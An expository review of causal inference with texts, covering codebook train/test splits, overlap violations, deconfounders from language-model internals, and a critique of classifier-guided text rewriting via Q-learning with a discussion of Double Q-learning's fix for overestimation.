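A randomised trial doesn't by itself separate the effects of features that occur together in a text. Suppose a clinic's polite reminders are also longer than its other reminders. If the clinic randomly assigns reminders to patients, the patients who receive polite ones will resemble the others, but the polite reminders will still be longer, because the trial randomises whole texts and not their features.

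### Learning a codebook from the texts

*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) describes the step from texts to features as a function $g$, called the *codebook function*. It takes a text and returns a few numbers, one of which might be 1 if a candidate's biography describes a lawyer and 0 otherwise. Researchers can define $g$ with a list of words such as "attorney" and "law school", train people to code the texts by hand, or fit a model that sorts the texts into topics.

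Researchers rarely know the best codebook in advance, so they develop it by looking at their texts. If they then estimate effects from the same texts, they may overfit. If someone tests 40 independent features at the 5% level and none has any effect, the chance that at least one looks significant is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or 87%. The problem is worse with text than with ordinary data because text allows so many codebooks and people easily find a reason for whatever pattern turns up.

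There is also an identification problem, which Egami and colleagues illustrate with an experiment on four people, where the outcomes are the texts they write. Persons 1 and 2 write about candidates' morals if treated and taxes if not. Persons 3 and 4 write about polarisation if treated and immigration if not. The researcher picks two people at random to treat and makes a category for every subject that comes up.

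| People treated | Categories found | Estimated effect on writing about morals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | morals, immigration | +100 points |
| One of 1 and 2, one of 3 and 4 (four ways) | all four | +50 points |
| 3 and 4 | taxes, polarisation | none, since the category does not exist |

The true average effect on writing about morals is 50 points. If the four categories were fixed in advance, the last row would give an estimate of zero, and the six equally likely estimates would average 50. When the categories are learned from the answers, one of the six estimates is missing, so the estimator has no average to compare with the true effect. How the researcher codes one person's answer also depends on which treatments the others received.

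Here the quantity itself changes from one random assignment to the next, whereas in the identification problems in earlier sections it was definite but the data could not determine it. In a larger experiment, all four subjects would come up every time, but a fitted topic model may still draw the boundaries between topics differently. The same can happen when texts are the treatments, if the method looks for features that predict the readers' responses.

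The 2018 version of *How to make causal inferences using texts* called this problem an "analyst-induced SUTVA violation", after the standard assumption that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment. The published version (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) renamed it the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference with Latent Variables".

### Separate texts for discovery and estimation

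Their solution is to develop the codebook on some of the texts and estimate effects on the others.

1. The researchers divide the texts at random into a training set and a test set, half and half by default. They put the test set away before doing anything else, including routine cleaning of the texts.
2. They develop the codebook on the training set and can try as many versions as they like.
3. They read training texts to check that each label fits what the codebook picks out. Then they fix the codebook, the labels and the plan of analysis.
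4. They apply the codebook to the test set, once, and estimate the effect. If the texts are treatments, they can compare the average outcome of the texts that have a feature with the average outcome of those that lack it.
5. They check that the codebook fits the test texts about as well as the training texts, but they may no longer change it.

The test set cannot alter the codebook, so the effect to be estimated is well defined. A chance pattern in the training set is also unlikely to recur in the test set.

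Egami and colleagues tried the procedure on attitudes to immigration. Respondents read about a man convicted of entering the United States illegally. In one version he had never been in prison, and in the other he had served two sentences, one for a violent crime, and had been deported once. The respondents then explained in their own words what should happen to him.

The first experiment reused a telephone survey of 1,300 people conducted in 2000. The second had 1,000 new respondents, with half of their answers in a training set and half in a test set. When the researchers opened the test set, they found that some of their topic labels were wrong. They had tried to fit every topic under "prison", "deport" or "allow to stay", but the answers contained other ideas. Relabelling the topics then would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they recruited another 1,000 people for a third experiment.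 Two of the researchers labelled the topics independently and compared their labels before opening the new test set.

The final codebook had eleven topics. Respondents who read about the criminal record wrote more about deportation and maximum punishment. The others more often wrote that the man should be allowed to stay or that it depended on the circumstances. All three experiments found effects in the same direction, so the mistake probably did not change the conclusion, but correcting it properly required a new sample. Even without a mistake, splitting the texts makes the standard error of an estimated effect about 41% larger, because only half of them are used to estimate it.

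Analysts often avoid that loss with *cross-validation*, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test set. Egami and colleagues reject it here because a person who has studied one part cannot forget it before studying the next, and because each round may produce a codebook that measures something slightly different.

In a second application, the texts were the treatments. The researchers searched 113,424 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency, for features that affect whether the company responds in time. With so many texts, 10% were enough for discovery, which left 90% for estimation. They found eight features. Detailed complaints and complaints about loan payments were more likely to get a timely response, and complaints about debt collectors were less likely to.

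The split does not make these differences causal. The clinic's estimate for politeness would still be 11 points instead of 5, because polite reminders are longer in both halves. Egami and colleagues can interpret a simple difference as the effect of a feature only if every other feature is either unrelated to it or irrelevant to the outcome. The analysis of the complaints requires a further assumption because nobody assigned them at random, and people who write detailed complaints may also be better at pursuing them.

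### When the text determines the feature

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, explain why holding the whole text fixed fails to correct for unknown features that distort the comparison. Adjustment requires overlap, which here would mean finding polite and blunt messages with exactly the same words. No such messages exist, because the words of a message determine whether it is polite. Given the whole text, the probability of politeness is therefore 0 or 1.

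They call the violation "apparent" because the adjustment doesn't need the whole text. Words like "please" may express politeness and nothing else, and there is no reason to hold those fixed. Let $T$ be 1 for a polite text and 0 for a blunt one, and let $U$ stand for the other parts of the text that affect the outcome $Y$. Gui and Veitch estimate a *controlled direct effect*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{U\mid T=1}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big(Y\mid U,\ \mathrm{do}(T=1)\big) - \mathbb{E}\big(Y\mid U,\ \mathrm{do}(T=0)\big)\Big],$$

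where $\mathrm{do}(T=0)$ means that somebody makes the text blunt, as opposed to finding a text that is blunt already. In words, it is the average loss if the writers of the polite texts had dropped the politeness and kept the rest. If politeness also leads people to add, say, a longer explanation, the effect of the explanation does not count.

The key assumption is that the rest of the text leaves the feature open:

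$$0 < P(T=1\mid U) < 1.$$

They also assume that the text contains everything that influences both its tone and the outcome, and that readers perceive the tone the writer intended. In the clinic's early records, the patient's name and a word of thanks always appeared together, which violates the overlap assumption. This violation is in the data itself, so no summary of the text would repair it.

The method has three steps.

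1. Fit a language model that predicts two outcomes for each text, one as if it were polite and one as if it were blunt.
2. Treat this pair of numbers as a summary of the text, and estimate the probability of politeness from the pair alone.
3. Combine the predictions and probabilities in a doubly robust estimate, like the one for refugee placements.

In the clinic example, a perfect model would assign the pair (35%, 30%) to every long reminder and (25%, 20%) to every short one. Since 80% of the reminders with the first pair are polite, as are 20% of those with the second, overlap now holds, and comparing reminders with the same pair gives the correct difference of 5 points. However, the part of the network that predicts outcomes for blunt texts learns only from blunt texts, so its prediction for a polite one is an extrapolation unless it relies on features that both kinds share.

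Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music, using artificial outcomes so that they knew the true effect. The feature was whether a review gave five stars rather than one or two. CD reviews gave five stars less often than other reviews, and the artificial outcome was 10 or 20 units lower for CDs, while five stars added only 1 unit. The analysis did not include the product type, so the model had to infer it from the text. The comparison method uses the same predicted outcomes but skips the last two steps.

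| Noise | Effect of CDs | Bias, outcome model alone | Bias, full method | Coverage, outcome model alone | Coverage, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 0.100 | 0.069 | 0% | 57% |
| Low | 20 | 0.376 | 0.059 | 0% | 84% |
| High | 10 | 0.563 | 0.088 | 0% | 87% |
| High | 20 | 0.548 | 0.049 | 0% | 80% |

*Coverage* is how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect. The full method is much better, but its intervals are still too narrow. Gui and Veitch suspect this is because the outcome model was not accurate enough. The full method had the smaller bias in three of four further tests where the true effect was zero.

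They then estimated the effect of politeness on whether consumers' complaints to the same US agency got a response within 15 days. Without adjustment, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get one. After adjustment, politeness raised the probability by 20 points, with an interval from 17 to 23. The estimate could reverse like this if people write more politely about problems that companies are slow to answer. The outcome model alone gave 19.5 points, but this is hardly independent support, since the two methods share the same predicted outcomes.

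### Texts that a language model has produced

A newer design makes the representation of the text part of the experiment. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2024) have an open language model write the texts, or repeat existing ones word for word, and record the numbers inside the model from which it produced each text. With randomness switched off, these numbers determine the text completely, so they contain all of its features. In practice, they keep only the 4,096 numbers for the last token (a word or part of a word), which is an approximation.

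Holding all the numbers fixed would again destroy overlap, because they determine the feature too. Imai and Nakamura therefore train a network to compress them into a *deconfounder*, a shorter summary that keeps what is needed, besides the feature, to predict the outcome. They estimate the probability of the feature from this summary only after training the network. Gui and Veitch's network also learns to predict the feature during training, to avoid losing information about confounders. Imai and Nakamura object that this preserves the information that makes the feature predictable with certainty.

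Their main assumption is *separability*, which means that the feature must not be a function of the other features that affect the outcome, nor those features a function of it. One must be able to imagine the same biography with and without military service. Under this assumption the design identifies

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(1,U) - Y(0,U)\big],$$

the average effect of the feature over all the texts, and not only over those that have it.

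In simulations with 4,000 generated biographies and artificial outcomes, the 95% intervals contained the true effect about as often as they should when separability held. Imai and Nakamura then made the feature and the confounder two topics with many words in common, such as "college" and "senator". Every method did badly, but with theirs many of the estimated probabilities were close to zero, which an analyst could take as a sign that something was wrong.

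They also reanalysed a real experiment in which people rated biographies of congressional candidates from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They took the internal numbers from the language model as it repeated each biography. Of the 5,291 ratings, 362 were for candidates whose biography contained "military", "veteran" or "army".

| Method | Effect of military background | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | −4.3 | −4.3 to −4.2 |
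| Gui and Veitch | 45.7 | 33.7 to 57.7 |
| Imai and Nakamura | 4.9 | 1.9 to 8.6 |

An effect of 46 points on a 100-point scale is not credible. The two older methods estimated the probability of a military background at below 1% or above 99% for every rating, so overlap had failed completely. The comparison uses one dataset, in which few texts have the feature, and was made by the inventors of the method that performed best. It is still a good reason to be careful with the 20-point effect of politeness.

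The estimate of 4.9 is plausible, but its interval may be too narrow. There were 1,246 biographies, so the 362 ratings probably concern fewer than a hundred candidates with a military background, and a few unusual ones could shift the result. The network may also fail to find the right summary of the language model's internal numbers, even though those numbers are known. Imai and Nakamura suggest a more direct test of separability, in which a person or a language model changes only the feature in each text and new readers rate the edited texts. This test is more convincing because it requires new outcomes.

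### Searching for the most influential feature

Someone who wants to improve a text may not know which feature to study. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, propose looking for the one with the largest effect. In their example, an instructor wants a course description that attracts more students. A candidate feature is a function $f$ that scores each description, for example between 0.05 and 0.95, like the share of readers who would call it formal. Turning the feature on means giving more weight to existing descriptions with high scores, and turning it off means giving more weight to those with low scores, so the method never has to evaluate a new description.

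It chooses $f$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f\cdot(Y - m)\big],$$

where $Y$ is enrolment and $m$ is the average enrolment of courses with the same content and circumstances. If any function is allowed, the best $f$ gives the top score to every description with an expected enrolment above $m$, and the bottom score to the rest.

This is the maximisation of an estimate, so it is subject to the optimiser's curse. Suppose descriptions have no effect at all, and enrolments vary around $m$ by chance, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 20 students. Since every description is unique, a flexible enough function can give 0.95 to each course that happened to do well and 0.05 to each that did badly. Courses that did well exceed $m$ by 16 students on average, and the others fall short by 16. The apparent effect of the feature is

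$$(0.95 - 0.05)\times 16 \;-\; (0.05 - 0.95)\times 16 \approx 29 \text{ students}.$$

On new courses, the effect of the same feature would average zero. Wibisono and Wang therefore recommend checking the learned feature on held-out data, which they prove gives valid confidence intervals for its value. The intervals do not rule out that another feature has a larger effect, and they present the method mainly as a tool for exploration.

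A causal estimate still requires that the recorded facts about a course include everything that affects both its description and its enrolment. If formal descriptions are also longer, and the analysis does not hold length fixed, the estimate combines the effects of formality and length. The search should also cover only what the writer can change. An instructor describing a Bayesian statistics course can't change its subject to organic chemistry, and a consumer with a complaint about a debt collector can't make it about a mortgage.

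### From an average effect to one new text

Each of these designs estimates an average over texts that already exist. The average can be accurate and still be a poor guide to a particular new text. Suppose politeness raises the reply rate of long reminders by 10 points and lowers that of short ones by 15. Since 80 of the clinic's 100 polite reminders are long, the controlled direct effect is

$$0.8\times 10 - 0.2\times 15 = 5 \text{ points},$$

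the same as before. A receptionist who relies on this figure and adds politeness to a new short reminder will lose 15 points.

Texts with the same feature can also differ in other ways that matter. Egami and colleagues give the example of a biography that mentions military service and then adds that the candidate was dishonourably discharged. Even without such extremes, an average effect leaves a lot of uncertainty about which of two texts will be rated higher. Suppose military service adds 4.9 points to a rating on average, and true average ratings have a standard deviation of 10 both among biographies that mention it and among those that don't. A randomly chosen biography with military service then has a higher true average rating than one without it about 63% of the time.

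The reliable way to learn the value of a new text is to test it on real readers. The test measures the effect of the whole text without identifying which feature was responsible, but someone who only has to choose a reminder may not need to know. Estimated feature effects are useful for deciding which drafts to test. They are a weaker guide when a computer writes the draft by maximising a fitted score, because the draft may combine features in ways that no existing text does.

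## Rewriting text by gradient ascent on a classifier

A computer can write the draft by changing a text until a fitted model gives it a high score. *Policy Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (Zhang, Wang and Dhillon, February 2025) describes such a method, designed for decisions in several stages where the outcome appears only at the end. For example, an app might send a patient one message this week and another next week, and then ask about the patient's mood. The method looks for the rewording of each message that makes a good final outcome most likely.

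### How the algorithm works

Gradient ascent needs numbers that can change in small steps, so the algorithm works on *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. The model here is T5, whose encoder turns text into embeddings and whose decoder turns embeddings back into text. Zhang, Wang and Dhillon trained T5 on 10,000 news summaries to repeat its input. On 2,000 other summaries, its output matched the input almost word for word.

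Suppose each record contains a first message $a_1$, a second message $a_2$ and the final outcome. The algorithm works backwards from the last stage.

1. It fits a classifier to the outcomes. Given the embeddings of both messages, the classifier returns a probability of a good outcome, $\hat Q_2(a_1, a_2)$.
2. For each record, it keeps the first message fixed and runs gradient ascent on the embedding of the second, which raises the classifier's probability.
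3. It fits another classifier, which predicts this raised probability from the first message alone:

$$\hat Q_1(a_1) \approx \max_{a}\,\hat Q_2(a_1, a).$$

4. To rewrite a new text, it runs gradient ascent on the classifier for the relevant stage, with 15 steps for a first message and 10 for a second, and decodes the result into words.

The third step replaces the recorded outcome with a prediction because the recorded outcome also depends on the second message that the patient happened to get. A good first message followed by a bad second one may have a bad recorded outcome, although the app would send a better second message in future. The maximum is meant to be the value of the first message if the app then sends the best second message it can. Methods that estimate values this way belong to a family called *Q-learning*, where $Q$ stands for the value of an action in a given situation.

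The embedding at the end of an ascent usually lies between the embeddings of real texts, but the decoder still has to turn it into words. To avoid garbled results, the algorithm uses another language model, GPT-2-Large, to select a version whose wording is fairly probable.

The method often makes small, sensible edits. It changed "Avoid reaching out for social support" to "Consider reaching out for social support", and it replaced "less stars" with "5 stars" in "If I could give less stars, I would". Another edit made the text more positive but garbled it, turning "I didn't even eat it" into "I didno't even taste itit was so good!"

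### The tasks and the automatic scores

Zhang, Wang and Dhillon report three main tasks and add a fourth in an appendix.

**Mental-health messages.** The language model GPT-4o wrote the messages. For each of the nine symptoms in a standard depression questionnaire, it listed 25 things a person with the symptom should do and 25 they shouldn't. The researchers removed the words "you should" and "you shouldn't", then assigned each patient in their data a message about the symptom that had worsened most, using a coin toss to choose between the two lists. A message counts as effective if it came from the "should" list and ineffective if it came from the "shouldn't" list. The outcome therefore reflects how GPT-4o classified the advice, not whether any patient felt better.

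**Replies to hate speech.** The dialogues come from DIALOCONAN, a collection that people and language models wrote together. The aim is to make aggressive replies respectful.

**Reviews.** The aim is to turn negative sentences from Yelp reviews into positive ones. The appendix reports the same task for Amazon reviews, with 900 training pairs for each of the four combinations of positive and negative sentences, and 500 negative sentences for testing.

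They compared the method with two older ones. *Prompt-Edit* changes a sentence word by word and uses a language model to judge each change. *Delete-and-Retrieve* removes the words that carry the unwanted tone, looks up a sentence with similar content and the desired tone, and combines it with the remaining words. The table shows the share of rewritten texts that a separate classifier judged to be positive, effective or respectful.

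| Task | Single-stage version | Two-stage version | Two-stage, sampled twice | Prompt-Edit | Delete-and-Retrieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 23.7% | 41.1% | 57.3% | 23.1% | 23.3% |
| Hate speech | 67.3% | 52.1% | 63.5% | 55.9% | 43.9% |
| Yelp | 72.9% | 77.7% | 90.5% | 74.8% | 88.0% |
| Amazon | 48.2% | 54.5% | 58.4% | 41.6% | 40.2% |

The version that samples twice beats both older methods on every task. The benefit of the backward step is less clear. On an average that also includes fluency and similarity to the original, the plain two-stage version beats the single-stage one only on the mental-health messages (40.7 against 34.3) and is slightly behind on the other three tasks.

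A further experiment used outcomes that software can check exactly. ChatGPT inserted the word "good" into 1,000 Yelp reviews and "bad" into another 1,000. The researchers paired the reviews and set each pair's outcome by how many of its reviews contained "good". A rewrite succeeded if it contained "good". The method succeeded for 88.0% of second texts and 96.9% of first texts. After the researchers added a second pair of words, "happy" and "sad", these figures fell to 80.5% and 74.1%, respectively.

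This is the best evidence that the method can find what matters in a text. It also shows that the ascent sometimes fails even when the outcome depends on a single word.

### Whether the records determine the value of an edit

A user of the method wants to know what will happen if the app changes a particular message. Let $x$ be the original text and $a$ the text that the patient receives. The value of an edit is

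$$V(x, a) - V(x, x).$$

Every text in the algorithm's records went out unedited, so $a = x$ every time and there are no outcomes for pairs in which the two differ. This point and the criticisms of the training targets below do not appear in the paper and are inferences from how the algorithm works.

The missing edits matter if the original text carries information about the situation. Suppose doctors write cheerful messages to patients who are recovering and sombre messages to the others. A month later, 70% of the first group and 40% of the second feel well. The 30-point difference might come from the patients' condition, the wording, or both. The records determine only the sum of the two effects, as with the clinic's use of names and thanks. A classifier that takes only the text as input will score the cheerful messages 30 points higher whatever the cause, and the app will then rewrite the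 sombre messages to be cheerful. If the difference came entirely from the patients' condition, the rewriting will not change how many patients feel well.

The problem is much less serious in the paper's own tasks. How positive a review sounds depends on the words the reader sees, whatever the writer first wrote. In the mental-health data, a coin toss determined the choice of list, so the choice did not depend on the patient's condition. But a company that applied the method to its old emails would have no such protection.

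Even when the value depends only on the final text, the records must contain texts like those the ascent produces. The same researchers had discussed this difficulty a year earlier in *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and Dhillon, 2024), a study of people who edit a language model's suggestions. They pointed out that most word sequences have practically no chance of occurring as a human edit, so the overlap condition fails and the effect of a specific edit is hard to identify.

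Their solution was to ask a more modest question. Let $f$ measure some aspect of style, such as how much more formal an edit makes the text. They estimated the effect of a tiny change in that style,

$$\lim_{\delta\to 0}\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y(f+\delta)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(f)]}{\delta},$$

where $Y(f)$ is the outcome that would follow an edit with style change $f$. They recommend this for changes that people often made in the past, because the records then contain many examples. Their data also included both the suggestion and the edit, so it was possible to compare different edits of similar suggestions.

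The 2025 algorithm has neither advantage, because it has no recorded edits and takes 10 or 15 steps towards a higher classifier score. We can't infer much about the effect of 15 steps from the effect of a tiny change, since added formality may stop helping or start to hurt along the way. Zhang and colleagues had noted that their earlier method evaluates existing strategies but does not search for the best one. They suggested Q-learning for the search, which requires stronger assumptions because it compares many texts that nobody has tried.

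### A maximum as a training target

Gradient ascent raises the estimated score by more than the true one, as in the example of the machine part. In a one-stage problem, this error affects only the output text. Here the inflated score is also used as a training target for the first stage.

A small example shows how errors in the second-stage estimates can affect the first choice. Suppose the app can start with message A or message B and then choose among four second messages. Whichever second message they get, 52% of patients do well after A and 50% after B, so the app should start with A. However, the old records contain few patients who received B, so the second-stage estimates are less accurate after B. The errors in this example are independent and normally distributed.

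| First message | True success rate | Standard deviation of second-stage errors | Average of the highest second-stage estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 1 point | 53.0% |
| B | 50% | 5 points | 55.2% |

The figures in the last column follow from Smith and Winkler's result that the highest of four standard normal errors averages 1.03. They are the training targets for the first stage. Because they favour B, the app will start with the worse message about 72% of the time.

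The error is in the first-stage targets, so checking the first-stage fit will not reveal it. All patients who received B have exactly the same target, say 55%, so a model can reproduce the targets perfectly. Fitting to more first-stage records would still give 55%.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove that such overestimates do not require random errors. Suppose that $m$ actions have the same true value, and that the errors in their estimates sum to zero but have a mean square of $C > 0$. Then the highest estimate is too high by at least

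$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}.$$

With four messages and a typical error of 5 points, this is $5/\sqrt 3$, or about 2.9 points. The errors may come from any source, such as noise or a model that is too simple.

In the text algorithm, gradient ascent can change the first message continuously instead of choosing between A and B. The first-stage classifier has learned from targets that are highest where the second stage overestimates most, so the ascent will tend to favour first messages after which the second-stage classifier is unreliable. Zhang, Wang and Dhillon note that the first stage depends on the second, and offer this as context for the results with inserted words. When they added the second pair of words, success fell more in the first stage than in the second, which fits the explanation but could have other causes.

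The targets could also be too similar to be useful. If ten steps of ascent can raise almost any second message to a probability near 100%, every first message will get nearly the same target, and the first-stage classifier will have nothing to learn. Plotting the targets would show whether this happens.

### Double Q-learning

The standard remedy dates from 2010, when van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, proposed using one set of estimates to choose an action and another set to score it. Ordinary Q-learning learns from a series of experiences. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

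$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Double Q-learning keeps two tables of estimates, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$, and uses each experience to update only one of them, chosen at random. When it updates $Q^A$, the target is

$$r + \gamma\, Q^B(s', a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q^A(s', a').$$

An update to table A uses A to choose the next action and table B to estimate that action's value. The roles are swapped when B is updated.

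Van Hasselt illustrates the benefit of Double Q-learning with roulette. The player can make any of 170 bets of one dollar, or walk away with nothing. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so the player should walk away. Each bet leads back to the same table, so its target includes the highest estimate among all 171 actions. A few lucky spins raise that highest estimate, and the updates spread it to every bet. After 100,000 rounds of updates with a common choice of step sizes, ordinary Q-learning estimated the value of every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Different step sizes lowered the estimates to about $9.60. Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster.

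The estimates for the bets agree to within a few cents, but all are wrong by more than $22. Agreement among estimates doesn't show that they are accurate if they are all learned from the same inflated maximum.

When one estimate chooses the action and another scores it, the second score is right on average for the chosen action. But that action is sometimes not the best one, so the average score can be below the best action's value. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* describes the two methods as having opposite biases, which is correct if the aim is to estimate the best possible value. The second score is still the right one for estimating the value of the chosen action.

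In the example with messages A and B, suppose the app has a second set of records of the same size. It chooses the second message using the first set and scores that message using the new set. The targets then average 52% for A and 50% for B, and the app starts with A about 65% of the time, up from 28%. The remaining mistakes come from noise in the new scores, and more records would reduce them.

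Applying this to text would be fairly simple. One could split the records into halves, fit a second-stage classifier to each, run the ascent on one classifier and use the other's probability as the training target. Zhang, Wang and Dhillon present using a single model as an advantage because it needs less data. That matters with only a few thousand records, but the search and the training target then share the same errors.

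A second model helps more when it is more separate from the first. Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the idea to a neural network that learned to play Atari video games. To keep the change small, they had the current network choose the action and an older copy score it. They acknowledge that this does not fully separate the two. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that the method reduced overestimation three- to fivefold and improved median performance by 20% on 49 games. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) trains two value functions on each other's estimates, which reduces overestimation further and performs better overall on 57 games.

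Another experiment by van Hasselt and colleagues shows why it matters to separate choosing an action from scoring it, even without noise. They gave ten actions equal true values in every state, then fitted a curve for each action through or near its exact values in some of the states. The highest of the ten curves was above the truth almost everywhere. More flexible curves, which passed through every given point, produced larger overestimates between the points. Scoring the chosen action with a curve fitted to different points brought the estimate much closer to the truth.

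That worked because the gaps between the points were in different places. Two halves of one collection of Yelp reviews would have mostly the same gaps, so classifiers fitted to them could well agree about an embedding that resembles no review in either half.

### An engine whose equations all fit

Rawat gives an example in which the noise is zero, the model can represent the truth, and the values are still far off. Each period, a manager decides whether to keep or replace a bus engine, which has either low or high mileage.

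- Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and half of the time the engine then becomes high-mileage.
- Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and it stays high-mileage.
- Replacing an engine costs 0.5 and leads to a low-mileage engine.

The discount factor is 0.9. The best policy keeps the engine at low mileage and replaces it at high mileage. Let $L$ and $H$ stand for the two mileages. The values of the four actions under this policy must satisfy

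$$\begin{aligned}
Q(L,\text{keep}) &= 1 + 0.9\,\big[\tfrac12 Q(L,\text{keep}) + \tfrac12 Q(H,\text{replace})\big],\\
Q(L,\text{replace}) &= -0.5 + 0.9\,Q(L,\text{keep}),\\
Q(H,\text{keep}) &= 0.2 + 0.9\,Q(H,\text{replace}),\\
Q(H,\text{replace}) &= -0.5 + 0.9\,Q(L,\text{keep}).
\end{aligned}$$

Now suppose that nobody in the records ever replaced a high-mileage engine. The last equation drops out, which leaves three equations with four unknowns. One can choose any number for $Q(H,\text{replace})$ and solve for the others. Rawat sets it 10 too high:

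| Action | True value | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mileage, keep | 5.34 | 13.53 | 8.18 |
| Low mileage, replace | 4.31 | 11.67 | 7.36 |
| High mileage, keep | 4.08 | 13.08 | 9.00 |
| High mileage, replace (no records) | 4.31 | 14.31 | 10.00 |

The values in the table exactly satisfy every equation that can be checked against the records. The invented value has spread to the three actions with plenty of records, and even unlimited records of the same kind would not change the table. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows more generally that with limited data, infinitely many wrong sets of values can satisfy such equations perfectly.

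The manager would still make the right decision despite her wrong forecast, because replacing the high-mileage engine has the higher estimate, 14.31 against 13.08. If the invented value were instead too low by more than 2.31, keeping the high-mileage engine would look better. She would then keep it forever and get a total value of 2.00 instead of 4.31.

Noise adds a separate error. Rawat calculates that if the two estimates at high mileage have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, their maximum is too high by 0.18 on average. The true difference between the two actions is only 0.23.

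The second-stage text corresponds to the missing action. The training target for a first message is the second-stage classifier's score for an embedding produced by the ascent, and no record contains that embedding's outcome. The first-stage classifier can therefore fit its targets exactly and still be wrong, because the targets themselves can be wrong. The text algorithm has only two stages, so the error passes back once instead of circulating as it does with the engine.

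### New texts, but the same classifier

The researchers tested their method on texts they had not used for training. As in Egami and colleagues' work with codebooks, holding out texts guards against patterns that hold only in the training texts, provided the test involves new outcomes. Here the held-out texts serve only as starting points for gradient ascent on the same fitted classifier.

If the word "grandmother" happens to occur in eight positive training reviews and no negative ones, the classifier may learn to treat it as a sign of a positive review. Gradient ascent may then add the word to a new complaint about cold soup, and it will do the same to the next complaint. Testing on new texts therefore shows whether the method can raise the classifier's score from many starting points, but not whether a higher score means a better text.

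Zhang, Wang and Dhillon judged the results with a different classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa. This is much better than using the same classifier that the ascent maximised. The RoBERTa classifier has a different structure, and it rejected 43% of the rewritten mental-health messages, so it does not accept everything the ascent produces.

However, they trained it on the individual sentences of the same training set, so it may have learned from the same eight reviews that grandmothers are a good sign. Even a model fitted to separate data could share errors that come from how the data were produced. For example, GPT-4o's lists in the mental-health task contain at most 450 suggestions. If most of those beginning with "avoid" came from the "shouldn't" lists, any classifier might learn to associate the word with bad advice, and would then give a lower score to sensible advice to avoid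 coffee before bed.

The fluency score has a more direct problem, which is that GPT-2-Large, the model used to compute it, had also helped to select the output. That selection will have improved the new method's score. The researchers measured fluency by *perplexity*, which is low when a language model predicts each next token well. A perplexity of 160 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 160 equally likely tokens each time.

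A model can also easily get low perplexity without writing well. Another baseline, a semi-supervised autoencoder, had by far the lowest perplexity on Yelp, at 42.4, but Zhang, Wang and Dhillon explain that it tended to produce short, repetitive, positive phrases that had little to do with the original text.

### What human readers thought

Human ratings provide a better check for Yelp. Three graduate students who were native or fluent speakers of English rated the rewrites of 50 randomly chosen sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers shuffled the order so that the raters could not tell from a text's position which method had produced it. For this task, the ratings come close to true outcomes, because the aim is to write something that people find positive.

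| Measure | Two-stage, sampled twice | Prompt-Edit | Delete-and-Retrieve | Human rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive according to the classifier | 90.5% | 74.8% | 88.0% | |
| Sentiment, human rating | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 161.5 | 276.0 | 174.5 | |
| Fluency, human rating | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Similarity to the original, automatic | 65.3 | 69.8 | 65.8 | |
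| Preservation of content, human rating | 4.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Successful rewrites, human rating | 45.3% | 41.0% | 26% | 78% |

The classifier scores the new method above Delete-and-Retrieve for positive sentiment, but the readers rate it below. We would expect this if the ascent had exploited errors that the two classifiers share, but the evidence is weak. The new method leads by only 2.5 points on the classifier, which graded all the test sentences, while the readers saw 50. If average ratings vary between sentences with a standard deviation of about 1, the readers' difference of 0.2 is no larger than its standard error. The classifier and the readers agree that Prompt-Edit is less positive than the other two methods.

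The reversal on fluency is clearer. The new method's texts were far more predictable to GPT-2-Large than Prompt-Edit's, but the readers preferred Prompt-Edit's by half a point. Zhang, Wang and Dhillon suggest that Prompt-Edit often adds special characters such as "!!!", which raise the perplexity but don't bother human readers. This is plausible, and one of their examples contains such characters. It would explain why Prompt-Edit's score is worse than it should be. Using GPT-2-Large for selection may also have made the new method's score better than it should be, and the two effects can't be separated from the reported figures.

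The automatic scores understated the new method's faithfulness to the original text. Delete-and-Retrieve scored slightly higher, but readers thought it much less faithful than the new method. It once produced the same sentence about a menu as its rewrite of two unrelated complaints. A method can get a high sentiment score even if its rewrites change the subject.

The researchers counted a rewrite as successful if it scored at least 4 on each of sentiment, fluency and preservation. The new method succeeded 45.3% of the time, against 41.0% for Prompt-Edit and 26% for Delete-and-Retrieve. This is the strongest result in its favour, because people judged the rewrites and each rewrite had to do well on all three measures. The lead over Delete-and-Retrieve is probably real. The 4.3-point lead over Prompt-Edit is smaller than its standard error, which is about 6 points if all 150 ratings are independent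 and closer to 10 if three ratings of the same sentence tell us little more than one. The readers' agreement was only fair, and human writers succeeded 78% of the time.

So the method probably improves many Yelp sentences, but the human ratings don't cover the hate-speech replies or the mental-health messages, where a mistake would matter more.

### A test that would settle it

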